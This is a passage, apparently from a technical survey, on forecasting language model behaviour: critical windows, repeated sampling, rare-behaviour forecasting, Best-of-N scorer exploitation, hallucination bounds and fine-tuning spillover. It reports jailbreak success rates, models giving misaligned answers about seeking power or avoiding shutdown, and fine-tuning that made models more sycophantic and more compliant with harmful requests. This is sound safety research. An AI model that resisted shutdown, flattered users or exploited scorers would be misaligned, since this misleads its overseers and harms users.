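where $W$ is the weight of all other stories divided by the weight of pet stories. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $W = 1$, the limit is 0.085. If 60% of the model's pet stories are about cats, between 51% and 69% of the new ones will be. The critical window runs from the last point at which this is true to the point where nearly every new ending gives a cat story.

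The proof needs no assumption about what the text in each group looks like. But there may be no cut that satisfies both conditions, in which case the theorem does not apply. Features that emerge gradually, such as a slightly more formal tone, may have no narrow window.

The log-odds formula shows why windows can be so short. A token with probability 0.9 in one mode of behaviour and 0.001 in another adds $\ln 900$, or 6.8 nats, to the log-odds in favour of the first mode, which can raise that mode's probability from 1% to 90% in a single step. Weak evidence takes longer, as in one of Li and colleagues' examples, where a problem-solver takes a correct step with probability $0.5 + \Delta$ in a good mode and $0.5 - \Delta$ in a bad one. The window is about $1/\Delta^2$ steps wide, however long the solution is. Starting from even odds, reaching 99 to 1 takes about 14 steps for $\Delta = 0.2$ and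 about 230 for $\Delta = 0.05$.

As a first check, Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B complete five sentences by choosing between two words, such as "Pirate" and "Ninja". The chance of getting the same answers again jumped exactly where each choice appeared. This confirms that the method works, although the right locations were obvious in advance, unlike in free reasoning.

### Finding a window by resampling

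The procedure restarts the model from partial outputs, as in the previous section, but compares different cuts of the same output:

1. Let the model answer a question and record its final answer.
2. Cut the output at a series of points, for example after every tenth of its length.
3. Generate 100 new continuations from each cut.
4. Calculate the share of continuations that reach the original final answer.
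5. Look for neighbouring cuts between which that share rises by more than 50 percentage points.

The share has to reach 100% by the end, because the complete output contains the answer, but it can climb steadily or jump. With 100 continuations per cut, a jump of 50 points is too large to be chance. In an answer of 500 tokens, cuts at every tenth of its length locate the jump to within 50 tokens. Repeatedly halving that interval narrows it to a single token in about six more rounds.

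Li and colleagues applied this to 400 questions from each of seven sets of mathematics and reasoning problems. On the MATH set, they found windows in 42.2% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen-2.5-7B. The jumps occurred at important steps, such as when Phi-3 first wrote down a key formula in a problem about an arithmetic sequence.

Every model was less accurate with a window on every question set. The drop ranged from 3 percentage points, for Qwen on a set of algebra word problems, to 73, for Llama on easy science questions. On MATH it was between 36 and 46 points.

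Windows would be more common among wrong answers even if the reasoning behind them were no more abrupt, so this finding doesn't show that windows cause mistakes. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, a correct answer starts with a share of 90% and has little room to jump, while an incorrect one starts at 10% or less and has to climb to 100%. A fairer test would compare right and wrong answers that started with the same share. The method can still show where a particular wrong answer became hard to avoid, and developers could then fine-tune the model on examples of corrections at such points.

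Swapping a token for an alternative and generating several continuations from each version directly measures the token's effect on the answer. Testing only tokens about which the model was uncertain would save computing power, but *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows why this shortcut can mislead. A model may be uncertain between "company" and "company's" although the choice makes no difference to the answer. Uncertainty can at most suggest which tokens to test first.

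The same procedure can distinguish gradual persona drift from a sudden switch. A developer can save a conversation after every turn, continue each saved copy 100 times with the same next question, and record the share of continuations in which the persona appears. An increase of $\delta$ nats in the log-odds can raise a probability by at most $\tanh(\delta/4)$, so evidence of 0.5 nats per turn adds at most about 12 percentage points in one turn, and a jump of 50 points requires at least 2.2 nats. If the share rises by 10 points a turn, the developer can limit how much evidence accumulates, for example by starting a new conversation. If it jumps by 60 points after one message, the developer should examine that message.

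## Predicting rare outputs and false statements

A hundred continuations are enough to find a persona that appears in a third of them, but they will almost certainly miss an output that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts. A service that answers a million prompts a day would produce that output about 100 times daily. To predict such outputs, a forecaster has to estimate probabilities too small to measure in an ordinary test.

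### Repeated sampling

If a prompt leads to a certain output with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the output appears at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For $p = 0.0001$, the chance of getting the output at least once is 1% after 100 attempts, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. The chance of never getting it in $k$ attempts is close to $e^{-pk}$, so on a single prompt this chance falls exponentially with $k$.

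*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated attempts by Pythia models at 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to jailbreak several well-known models with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. But for most models, the failure rate averaged across problems or requests fell more slowly, as a power law.

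This happens because the easier prompts soon stop contributing failures, which leaves the few prompts with a tiny $p$. Suppose that the density of $p$ across prompts behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$ near zero. For large $k$, the average failure rate is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,C p^{b-1}\,dp \;\approx\; C\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,p^{b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant. Roughly speaking, the prompts that still fail after $k$ attempts are those with $p$ below $1/k$, and their share shrinks as $k^{-b}$.

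For example, let $p$ be spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so that $b = 1$. The average failure rate is about 10% after 100 attempts and 1% after 1,000. A single prompt with the average $p$ of 0.05 would fail 0.6% of the time after 100 attempts and practically never after 1,000. With $b = 0.5$, reducing failures tenfold takes 100 times as many attempts. Mixing tasks of different difficulty likewise makes the hazard rate of AI agents seem to fall.

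Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires a density of this form. This explains an exception in the data, where the failure rate for jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B fell faster than a power law. The jailbreaks succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of nearly resistant requests.

The usual way to estimate $b$ is to fit a line to the average failure rate on logarithmic scales. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the success rates of the individual prompts. If a prompt has no successes in 1,000 attempts, its $p$ is probably below a few thousandths but otherwise unknown, so they require only that the distribution put the right share of prompts in the lowest range. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold. But no finite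 sample can distinguish a prompt with $p = 10^{-9}$ from one that never succeeds, so the extrapolation still depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

### Forecasting rare behaviour at deployment

A developer usually wants to know what will happen on new prompts, not on more attempts at the old ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small evaluation to predict how the model will respond to the most dangerous of a much larger number of queries. Their method relies on each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an output to that query shows the behaviour. It has five steps:

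1. Draw $m$ queries from the same source as the queries expected in use, and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each. This takes repeated sampling, unless the behaviour is one exact text whose probability can be read off the model.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and record what share $S$ of the queries scored at least as high. For the top query of 1,000, the share is 1/1,000.
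4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = c - a\psi$.
5. Extend the line to $S = 1/n$ to predict the highest score among $n$ queries, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the tail approaches that of a Gumbel distribution, where the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls linearly as the threshold rises. As a result, $-\ln p$ for the worst query shrinks as a power of $n$.

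Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.000001 and the highest is 0.0001. The values of $-\ln p$ are 13.8 and 9.2, so ten times as many queries reduce $-\ln p$ by a third. Applying the same reduction again gives a forecast for the highest probability of $-\ln p = 6.1$ in 10,000 queries and 4.1 in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.002 and 0.017. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

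The total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a bad output. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a bad output, the chance of at least one is 39%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so a minority of forecasts seem to have been very far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average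 error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

The method also worked in a less adversarial setting, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under 100,000 system prompts. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 on questions where no system prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the cases where developers most need a forecast.

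In the test on dangerous substances, the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method. Erring on the high side is useful in a safety test, but it depends on the evaluation being representative. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's answers, or a change in the kind of query between evaluation and deployment. Either could make the forecast too low, as could a rare trigger. If one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that sets off the behaviour, an evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, in which case the ten highest scores will not reflect its effect. A deployment of 100,000 queries has an 86% chance of containing it. Measuring the probability of one exact text also understates the risk when the model could express the same content in many ways.

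### Coverage

When the rare output is a correct answer, repeated sampling becomes a way of solving problems. In Best-of-N sampling, the model writes $N$ answers and a scorer picks one. This can only work if the model gives good answers enough probability, which is what coverage measures. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile of a model $\hat\pi$ relative to a source $\pi$ of good answers as

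$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of the source's answers that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to write than the source is, so lower values are better. The expected shortfall of Best-of-N with an accurate scorer is provably of the same order as $\mathrm{Cov}_N$.

Two models with the same loss can have very different coverage. Suppose that each prompt has one correct answer. Model A gives it a probability of 5% on every prompt. Model B is nearly certain of it on 90% of prompts, but gives it a probability of only $e^{-30}$, or about $10^{-13}$, on the rest. Both have an average loss of 3.0 nats per answer:

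| | Loss on the correct answer | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 100 attempts | $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$ | 5% | 99.4% | 0 |
| Model B | $0.1 \times 30 = 3.0$ | 90% | 90% | 0.1 |

Model B is better for a single attempt and worse for 100. Reinforcement learning reweights what the model already writes, so with Model B it would also have nothing to reward on a tenth of the prompts. The loss doesn't show this because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas coverage measures how often the ratio is extreme.

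A low loss does guarantee some coverage. If $\mathrm{KL}$ is the amount by which the model's loss on a whole answer exceeds the lowest possible loss, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\ln (N/e)}$$

But excess loss adds up over the tokens of an answer. An excess of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the formula then requires about $10^{44}$ samples to guarantee a coverage profile of 10%. Real models do much better than this, so excess loss alone cannot explain their coverage.

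Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a property of training by log loss. If a model gives a training answer less than $1/N$ of its true probability, it loses at least $\ln N$ nats on that example compared with the true distribution. A model that did this on many examples could not make up the loss elsewhere, so training would prefer another one. For the model that fits $n$ training examples best, they prove a bound of the form

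$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{\text{fine complexity}}{\ln N} + \text{coarse complexity}$$

Each complexity term is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models in the class, divided by $n$. The fine term counts two models as different even if their log-probabilities differ only slightly, while the coarse term requires a difference of around $\ln N$. Neither term depends directly on the length of the answer.

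When training data lack a rare form of answer, a model's expected loss can be infinite even though it fails to cover very few answers. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a particular form and that a model trains on 500 answers. There is a 61% chance that none of them has that form. In that case, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives the form a probability of zero, so its expected loss on new answers is infinite, although the answers it fails to cover make up only 0.1% of the total.

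The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data exactly. This realizability condition also limits the guarantees for imitation learning. The theorem also describes the best-fitting model rather than the one that training finds. For a simplified class of models, Chen and colleagues prove that a single pass of plain gradient steps can give coverage that worsens as answers get longer, and that rescaling the gradients removes this dependence on length.

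They also trained models to find paths in graphs. The loss kept improving during training, but coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage predicted success over many attempts better than the loss did. So the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not be the best one to sample from. Nobody can calculate the coverage profile for ordinary text, because that requires the true probability of each answer. A developer can instead compare checkpoints by how many held-out problems each one solves in $N$ attempts.

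### Why more samples can make the chosen answer worse

We have assumed so far that the scorer is accurate. An imperfect scorer will give some bad answers high scores, and drawing more samples makes it more likely that the samples include one of these answers.

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are good and get a score of 0.9, which is their true value. Another 0.1% are worthless, but the scorer mistakenly gives them 1. All the others are worthless and get 0. Best-of-N returns a mistaken favourite whenever one appears:

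| Samples | 1 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chosen answer is good | 10% | 65% | 95% | 37% | 0.7% |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this. Let $\epsilon$ be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the model's own answers. Let $C$ be the average ratio between the probability that a better policy gives its answers and the probability that the model gives them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we omit constants and logarithms, the reward lost compared with the better policy is at most about

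$$\frac{C}{N} + \epsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term is the risk that no good answer is among the samples, and the second is the harm from exploiting the scorer's errors. In the example, $C$ is 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.032, so the sum is smallest at about 74 samples, while the true optimum is 44. The second term reaches 1 at 1,000 samples, by which point most of the chosen answers are bad.

With the best choice of $N$, the loss in reward shrinks only as $\epsilon^{2/3}$, so a scorer with an eighth of the error reduces the loss by a factor of four. Huang and colleagues show that Best-of-N can't do better in general, although it does if no good answer is extremely unlikely under the model. They also give a method whose loss shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, which is optimal. It ignores answers that score below a threshold and picks each of the others with a probability proportional to how far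 its score exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 in the example, good answers have a weight of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and the bad answers that the scorer overrates have a weight of 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. The method would pick a bad answer about 1.2% of the time, however many samples the developer adds.

In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Best-of-N rose with $N$ and then fell, while the scores of the chosen answers stayed high. A developer who monitors only the scores would therefore miss the point at which more sampling starts to reduce accuracy. The accuracy of the new method hardly declined.

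### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

A model can also write plausible false statements, called hallucinations, when nothing selects for them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved a lower bound on how often they occur. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the bound to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". Its proof shows that generating only valid text is at least as hard as recognising whether text is valid.

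Suppose a set of plausible statements contains $V$ valid ones and $E$ false ones, and the training text contains only valid statements. In a classification test, half the items come from the distribution of the training text and half are false statements drawn at random. Any language model can take this test by accepting statements to which it assigns a probability above $1/E$ and rejecting the rest.

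The classifier can make two kinds of mistakes:

- **It accepts a false statement.** Each false statement makes up $1/(2E)$ of the test, but the model writes an accepted one with a probability of more than $1/E$. The model therefore generates these falsehoods at least twice as often as they appear in the test.
- **It rejects valid statements.** Suppose that the rejected valid statements make up a share $r$ of the training text, and so $r/2$ of the test. If the model is calibrated in the sense used here, it also generates statements below the threshold with a total probability of $r$, give or take an error $\delta$. At most $V/E$ of this can be valid, because there are only $V$ valid statements and each has a probability of at most $1/E$. The rest is false.

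Adding the two cases gives

$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{classification error} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

Classification is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a classifier cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones. Rejecting every date for that person misclassifies the valid items, and accepting every date misclassifies the false ones. When such people account for a share $M$ of the questions, the classification error is about $M/2$, so the rate of false statements is at least about $M$.

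We can estimate $M$ from the training text with a method due to Alan Turing. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a statement concerns fact $i$, and let the text contain $N$ independent statements. The expected probability that the next statement concerns a fact not yet seen is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N$. A fact appears exactly once with probability $Np_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$, so the expected share of statements whose fact appears only once is

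$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i N p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The two sums are nearly equal. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about birthdays mentioned only once, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the text never mentions. A calibrated model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It may still get the birthdays it saw once right, since their number is only used to estimate how many others it never saw.

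The full theorem subtracts corrections for finite data. With 364 wrong dates per person and a billion training statements, the lower limit on the error rate is about 19%, less any calibration error. With a million statements it is under 8%, so the simple 20% rule is a good approximation only for a large corpus. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient, calibrated method can have an error rate only slightly above the limit.

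The remaining assumption is calibration, which they justify as follows. Suppose that the statements above the threshold make up 80% of the text but the model gives them a total probability of 70%. Raising all their probabilities by a common factor would then lower the loss. At a minimum of the loss, no such rescaling can lower it further, so $\delta$ is zero. Later training may not preserve calibration. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. The bound therefore makes hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have gone through pretraining alone. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is a very poor model of text.

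### Tests of the bound and objections to it

In controlled simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once. To test the role of calibration, it gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. This made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved the hallucination rate, as the bound allows. The effect was strongest when many facts appeared only once. Such experiments test the mechanism well, but real corpora repeat facts in many wordings, so their repetitions are much harder to count.

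The bound also does not account for some hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of their paper, that few books and articles should be mentioned only once, because authors publicise their work. Yet models have often invented references. This does not contradict the bound, which is only a lower limit, but a forecast based on one-off mentions would have been much too low. The researchers suggest that the network may be a poor way to store titles. Their general inequality covers such cases too, since a model that is badly suited to a task also classifies badly. Models that read text as tokens, for example, are badly suited to counting letters and can miscount them, even though spelling follows clear rules.

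The original theory also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that this leaves practically no room for discovery, whereas in science some untested claims are much more plausible than others. They divide unseen statements into a frontier of plausible candidates and a much larger number of arbitrary falsehoods. If a share $\gamma$ of the frontier statements that a model writes are true, it makes

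$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

discoveries for every falsehood there. That is one discovery per falsehood if $\gamma$ is 0.5, and one for every nine if it is 0.1. The probability of writing unseen statements still depends on one-off facts, but how many of those statements are false depends on the field. The 20% rule is therefore suitable for birthdays and too pessimistic for subjects where a model can infer what it has not read.

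To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on materials science and gene regulation data with different shares of one-off facts. They counted an output as a discovery if it was a correct result that became known only after the model's original training data ended. Models trained on a larger share of one-off facts made more discoveries in both fields and both model families tested, and the link weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. This supports the idea that models learn from one-off facts to go beyond their training data. The result is only indirect evidence about false statements.

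*Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the original bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large compared with the number of unseen statements. Fixing this requires a further assumption about how probable unseen facts are. The conclusion that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate is therefore better supported than any particular hallucination rate.

Other theoretical work does not assume calibration and studies whether a learner can produce varied new text without errors. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies the trade-off between hallucination and mode collapse, in which a model avoids errors by producing only a narrow range of valid outputs. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that this trade-off has limits. It constructs problems where narrowing the output cannot bring the error rate below a fixed minimum, and allowing more errors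 cannot raise breadth above a fixed maximum. These results concern abstract languages and worst cases, so they do not provide an error rate for a real model.

### What abstention and grading change

Since a model can avoid false statements by abstaining, the bound cannot explain why hallucination persists after later training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 still hallucinates, though much less than earlier models. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade answers. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", which favours guessing. Such grading has the same effect in reinforcement learning.

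They propose a penalty for errors, stated in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, a model that is right with probability $q$ can expect

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, so answering with 80% confidence earns 0.2 points on average and answering with 60% confidence loses 0.6. Telling the model the penalty matters because it can then guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors are costly.

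Kalai and colleagues tested how this would affect a developer's choices, using 4,326 factual questions and four leading models of late 2025. As a simple remedy for hallucination, they had each model answer twice and judge whether its answers agreed. The model gave its first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The first two result columns of the table come from questions that did not mention grading, and the last comes from questions that stated a penalty of 1 point.

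| Model | Right answers, without and with the check | Wrong answers, without and with the check | Score under the stated penalty, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check removed a third to two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, the usual measure. Every model scored better with the check under the stated penalty. Whether a developer would adopt the check therefore depends on which of the two measures they use to choose methods.

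The check catches errors that vary between attempts, but not those that a model repeats every time, which may be why 9–20% of the answers were still wrong. The experiment did not train any model under the new grading, so it shows which methods the grading would favour, but not how much less a model trained with it would hallucinate. Stating the penalty did not make the models abstain often enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

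## Testing a prediction and judging the result

Checking for consistent answers lowered every model's accuracy but improved its score under a stated penalty for errors. A forecast can also look worse on one measure and better on another, so forecasters should decide how they will score it before anyone has the results.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test needs a measurement that can detect the predicted difference. According to TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), standard benchmarks give noisy scores close to random guessing for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters during their first 200 billion training tokens. A test based on such scores could therefore reject a correct theory of which of these models learns faster, or support a wrong one by chance.

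The scoring rule also has to suit the behaviour. Probability forecasts are often judged by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. But the Brier score barely separates forecasts of rare events. If a trait appears in 2% of rollouts, the right forecast has an expected score of 0.0196 and a forecast of zero has 0.0200. Log loss is stricter, because a forecast of zero gets an infinite loss if the event happens.

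Comparing a theory's predictions with a simple baseline shows whether the theory adds anything, and the baseline can be hard to beat. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a contest to predict which scientific findings would replicate. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. No team beat that score in the first round, all did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third.

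Pooling results can also make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose one AI system answers 90% of questions correctly and another answers 10%. A forecaster who knows only these two rates gets a pooled Brier score of 0.09, far better than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time, without predicting which questions either system will get right. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which took entries from September to November 2026, scores each system separately. Entrants submit code that predicts whether a system answered a question correctly, and the organisers run it on recorded answers they have never released.

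A rival theory helps only if it predicts a different result, because a result that both theories predict can't favour either. Researchers should also repeat the training with several random seeds, since results varied so much between seeds in the city models. They should keep some models out of the theory's development and test it on those, because testing the original models with new prompts can show whether a rule extends to other questions but not whether it extends beyond the models used to develop it.

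### Telling 1% from 2%

Suppose that one theory predicts a trait in 1% of rollouts and its rival predicts 2%. A hundred rollouts are far too few, since the trait would be completely absent 37% of the time at the lower rate and 13% at the higher. To keep the chance of choosing the wrong theory at about 5% in either case, the number of rollouts must be roughly

$$n = \left[\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} + \sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98}\right)}{0.02 - 0.01}\right]^2 \approx 1{,}550$$

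The square roots are the standard deviations of a single pass-or-fail result at each rate, and 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5% in one tail. With 1,550 rollouts, the theories predict about 16 and 31 cases. A cut-off near 22 separates them.

Comparing two measured rates, such as those of one model before and after training, takes more rollouts because both measurements contain noise. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level requires

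$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.0099 + 0.0196)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

rollouts from each checkpoint.

Both calculations assume independent rollouts, but outcomes of rollouts from the same prompt tend to be correlated. If $m$ rollouts share each prompt and their outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is smaller by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 23 prompts, 100 rollouts each and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is about 6, so 2,300 rollouts give as much information as about 390 independent ones. Sampling one rollout from each of 2,300 different prompts avoids this loss.

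More rollouts can't remove the variation between training runs. Suppose each recipe's rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. With one run of each, the difference between two recipes has a standard error of at least 0.7 points, so an observed difference of one point could easily be due to chance. Four runs of each recipe reduce that minimum to 0.35 points.

### The spillover contest

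A contest in October and November 2026 tested how well people and theories could predict the side effects of fine-tuning. It used experiments from *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026), which studied 24 propensities, tendencies such as sycophancy, risk-taking or claiming to be sentient. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 50 example answers for one propensity at a time and measured how all the others changed, an effect they call spillover. A language model scored the models' answers from 0 to 100. The researchers converted these scores to log-odds, which give a change near either end of the scale more weight than an equal change in the middle.

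Before the group released its data, one of its members invited outsiders to predict the results. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026), the organiser's post, explains the rules. Entrants filled in two tables of 24 by 24 cells, one for training each propensity up and one for training it down. They could also submit a written theory, which Claude turned into numbers. The score was the average rank correlation over the two tables. A forecast that ordered the changes perfectly would score 1, and one that contained no information would score about 0. Because only the order counted, making every predicted change ten times too large would not lower the score.

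All 16 entries did better than chance, but they scored between 0.19 and 0.36, far below the attainable score of about 0.85.

The top score was disputed. An outside entry called Quine left 672 of its 1,152 cells blank. The organiser had meant a blank to count as a forecast of no change, but the scoring program ignored blank cells. An invented example shows why this matters:

| Pair of propensities | Forecast | Measured change |
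|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| B | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| D | blank | +0.7 |
| E | blank | +0.5 |
| F | blank | −0.6 |

If the program ignores the blanks, the entry scores 1, because its three remaining forecasts are in perfect order. If the program counts the blanks as zeros, the entry scores 0.58, because it missed three large changes. Quine scored 0.36 and came first by the program's method, though its lead over the group's own best entries was within the margin of error. By the intended method, it scored 0.28 and came fifth. megasilverfist declared Quine the best outside entry, which is true under both methods.

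Ignoring blanks rewards entrants for skipping the hard cells, while treating them as zeros records forecasts the entrants may not have intended. Organisers could avoid the problem by rejecting incomplete entries or by filling every blank with the same announced baseline. Running the scoring program on a partly blank test entry before the contest would have revealed the mismatch.

Hunter and colleagues tested several other ways to predict the spillover from fine-tuning, and their scores help show how good 0.36 is. The comparison is only approximate because they combined the data slightly differently from the contest.

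| Basis of the forecast | Data needed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same pair of propensities in reverse | Other training runs on the same model | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with or without a theory | Definitions and test questions | 0.21–0.35 |
| The model's own prediction | Answers from the model | 0.24 |
| Change after training on neutral examples | Three training runs on the same model | 0.34 |
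| Effect of a system prompt that asks for the propensity | Answers from the model | 0.58 |
| Average change in the other runs | Other training runs on the same model | 0.58 |
| The same training on other models | Training runs on other models | 0.71 |

The average change in the other runs is a useful baseline because it hardly depends on which propensity the training targets. Many kinds of fine-tuning moved Qwen3.5-9B back towards the model it had been before its developers turned it into an assistant. For example, it claimed sentience more often and cared less about the user. Hunter and colleagues call this change "drift". Contest entrants had no access to such data, so comparing their predictions with the baseline is not a fair measure of their skill. But the baseline shows that a theory can score well on spillover without explaining why training one propensity affects another. A sharper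 test would subtract each model's drift from the results and score predictions only on the remaining change.

The contest is also weak evidence about which theory is best. Claude's forecasts with no theory were among the best, with a correlation of about 0.35. When the researchers repeated one such forecast with identical instructions, the correlation ranged from 0.29 to 0.35, which covers much of the gap between theories. An instruction to assume that training favours the simplest feature in the data tied for last. That doesn't refute a simplicity bias, because the score also depends on how well Claude guessed which feature would be simplest.

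A prediction method should be tested on held-out models because it can work on one model and fail on another. Examples in the prompt predicted the effects of fine-tuning well for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B (0.67) but poorly for the assistant version (0.16), which is the kind of model people use.

Some of the wrong predictions matter for safety. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, but a forecast based on correlations between human traits predicted the opposite. The experiments used one seed for each run, so individual results are less certain than the overall pattern. The researchers report downward training runs for only 7 of the 24 propensities. If the contest used the same runs, half of its score comes from less than a quarter of the data.

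### Predicting goals from a training history

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, May 2026) had much more success predicting what agents would pursue in situations that never occurred in training, though in a much simpler setting. The agents were small image-processing networks with 4.8 million parameters, not language models, and they moved through 8-by-8 mazes towards coloured shapes.

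Some agents learned to pursue one object, such as a red cross. Others had a second stage of training with a different object. This gave 108 agents, and further training runs with distracting objects in the maze raised the total to 298. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that had never been goals in training.

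Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces each network with ten numbers $w$, one for each colour or shape. If $\phi$ marks an object's colour and shape, the object's value to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

The matrix $S$ describes how strongly the agents respond to each feature and how much they confuse features with one another. The method predicts choices by taking the softmax of three values, one for each object and 0 for reaching neither. It predicts an agent's $w$ by simulating gradient steps on a simple version of the training task, one stage after another. Without distractors, each stage moves $w$ along one direction until the goal's value reaches a fixed level (1.43 with the published parameters).

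For an agent trained on red crosses, those parameters imply a value of 0.57 for a blue cross and −0.94 for a red diamond. The agent should therefore reach the blue cross first in

$$\frac{e^{0.57}}{e^{0.57} + e^{-0.94} + e^{0}} = 56\%$$

of episodes, the red diamond in 12%, and neither in 32%. Shape matters more than colour here, as it generally did in the experiments.

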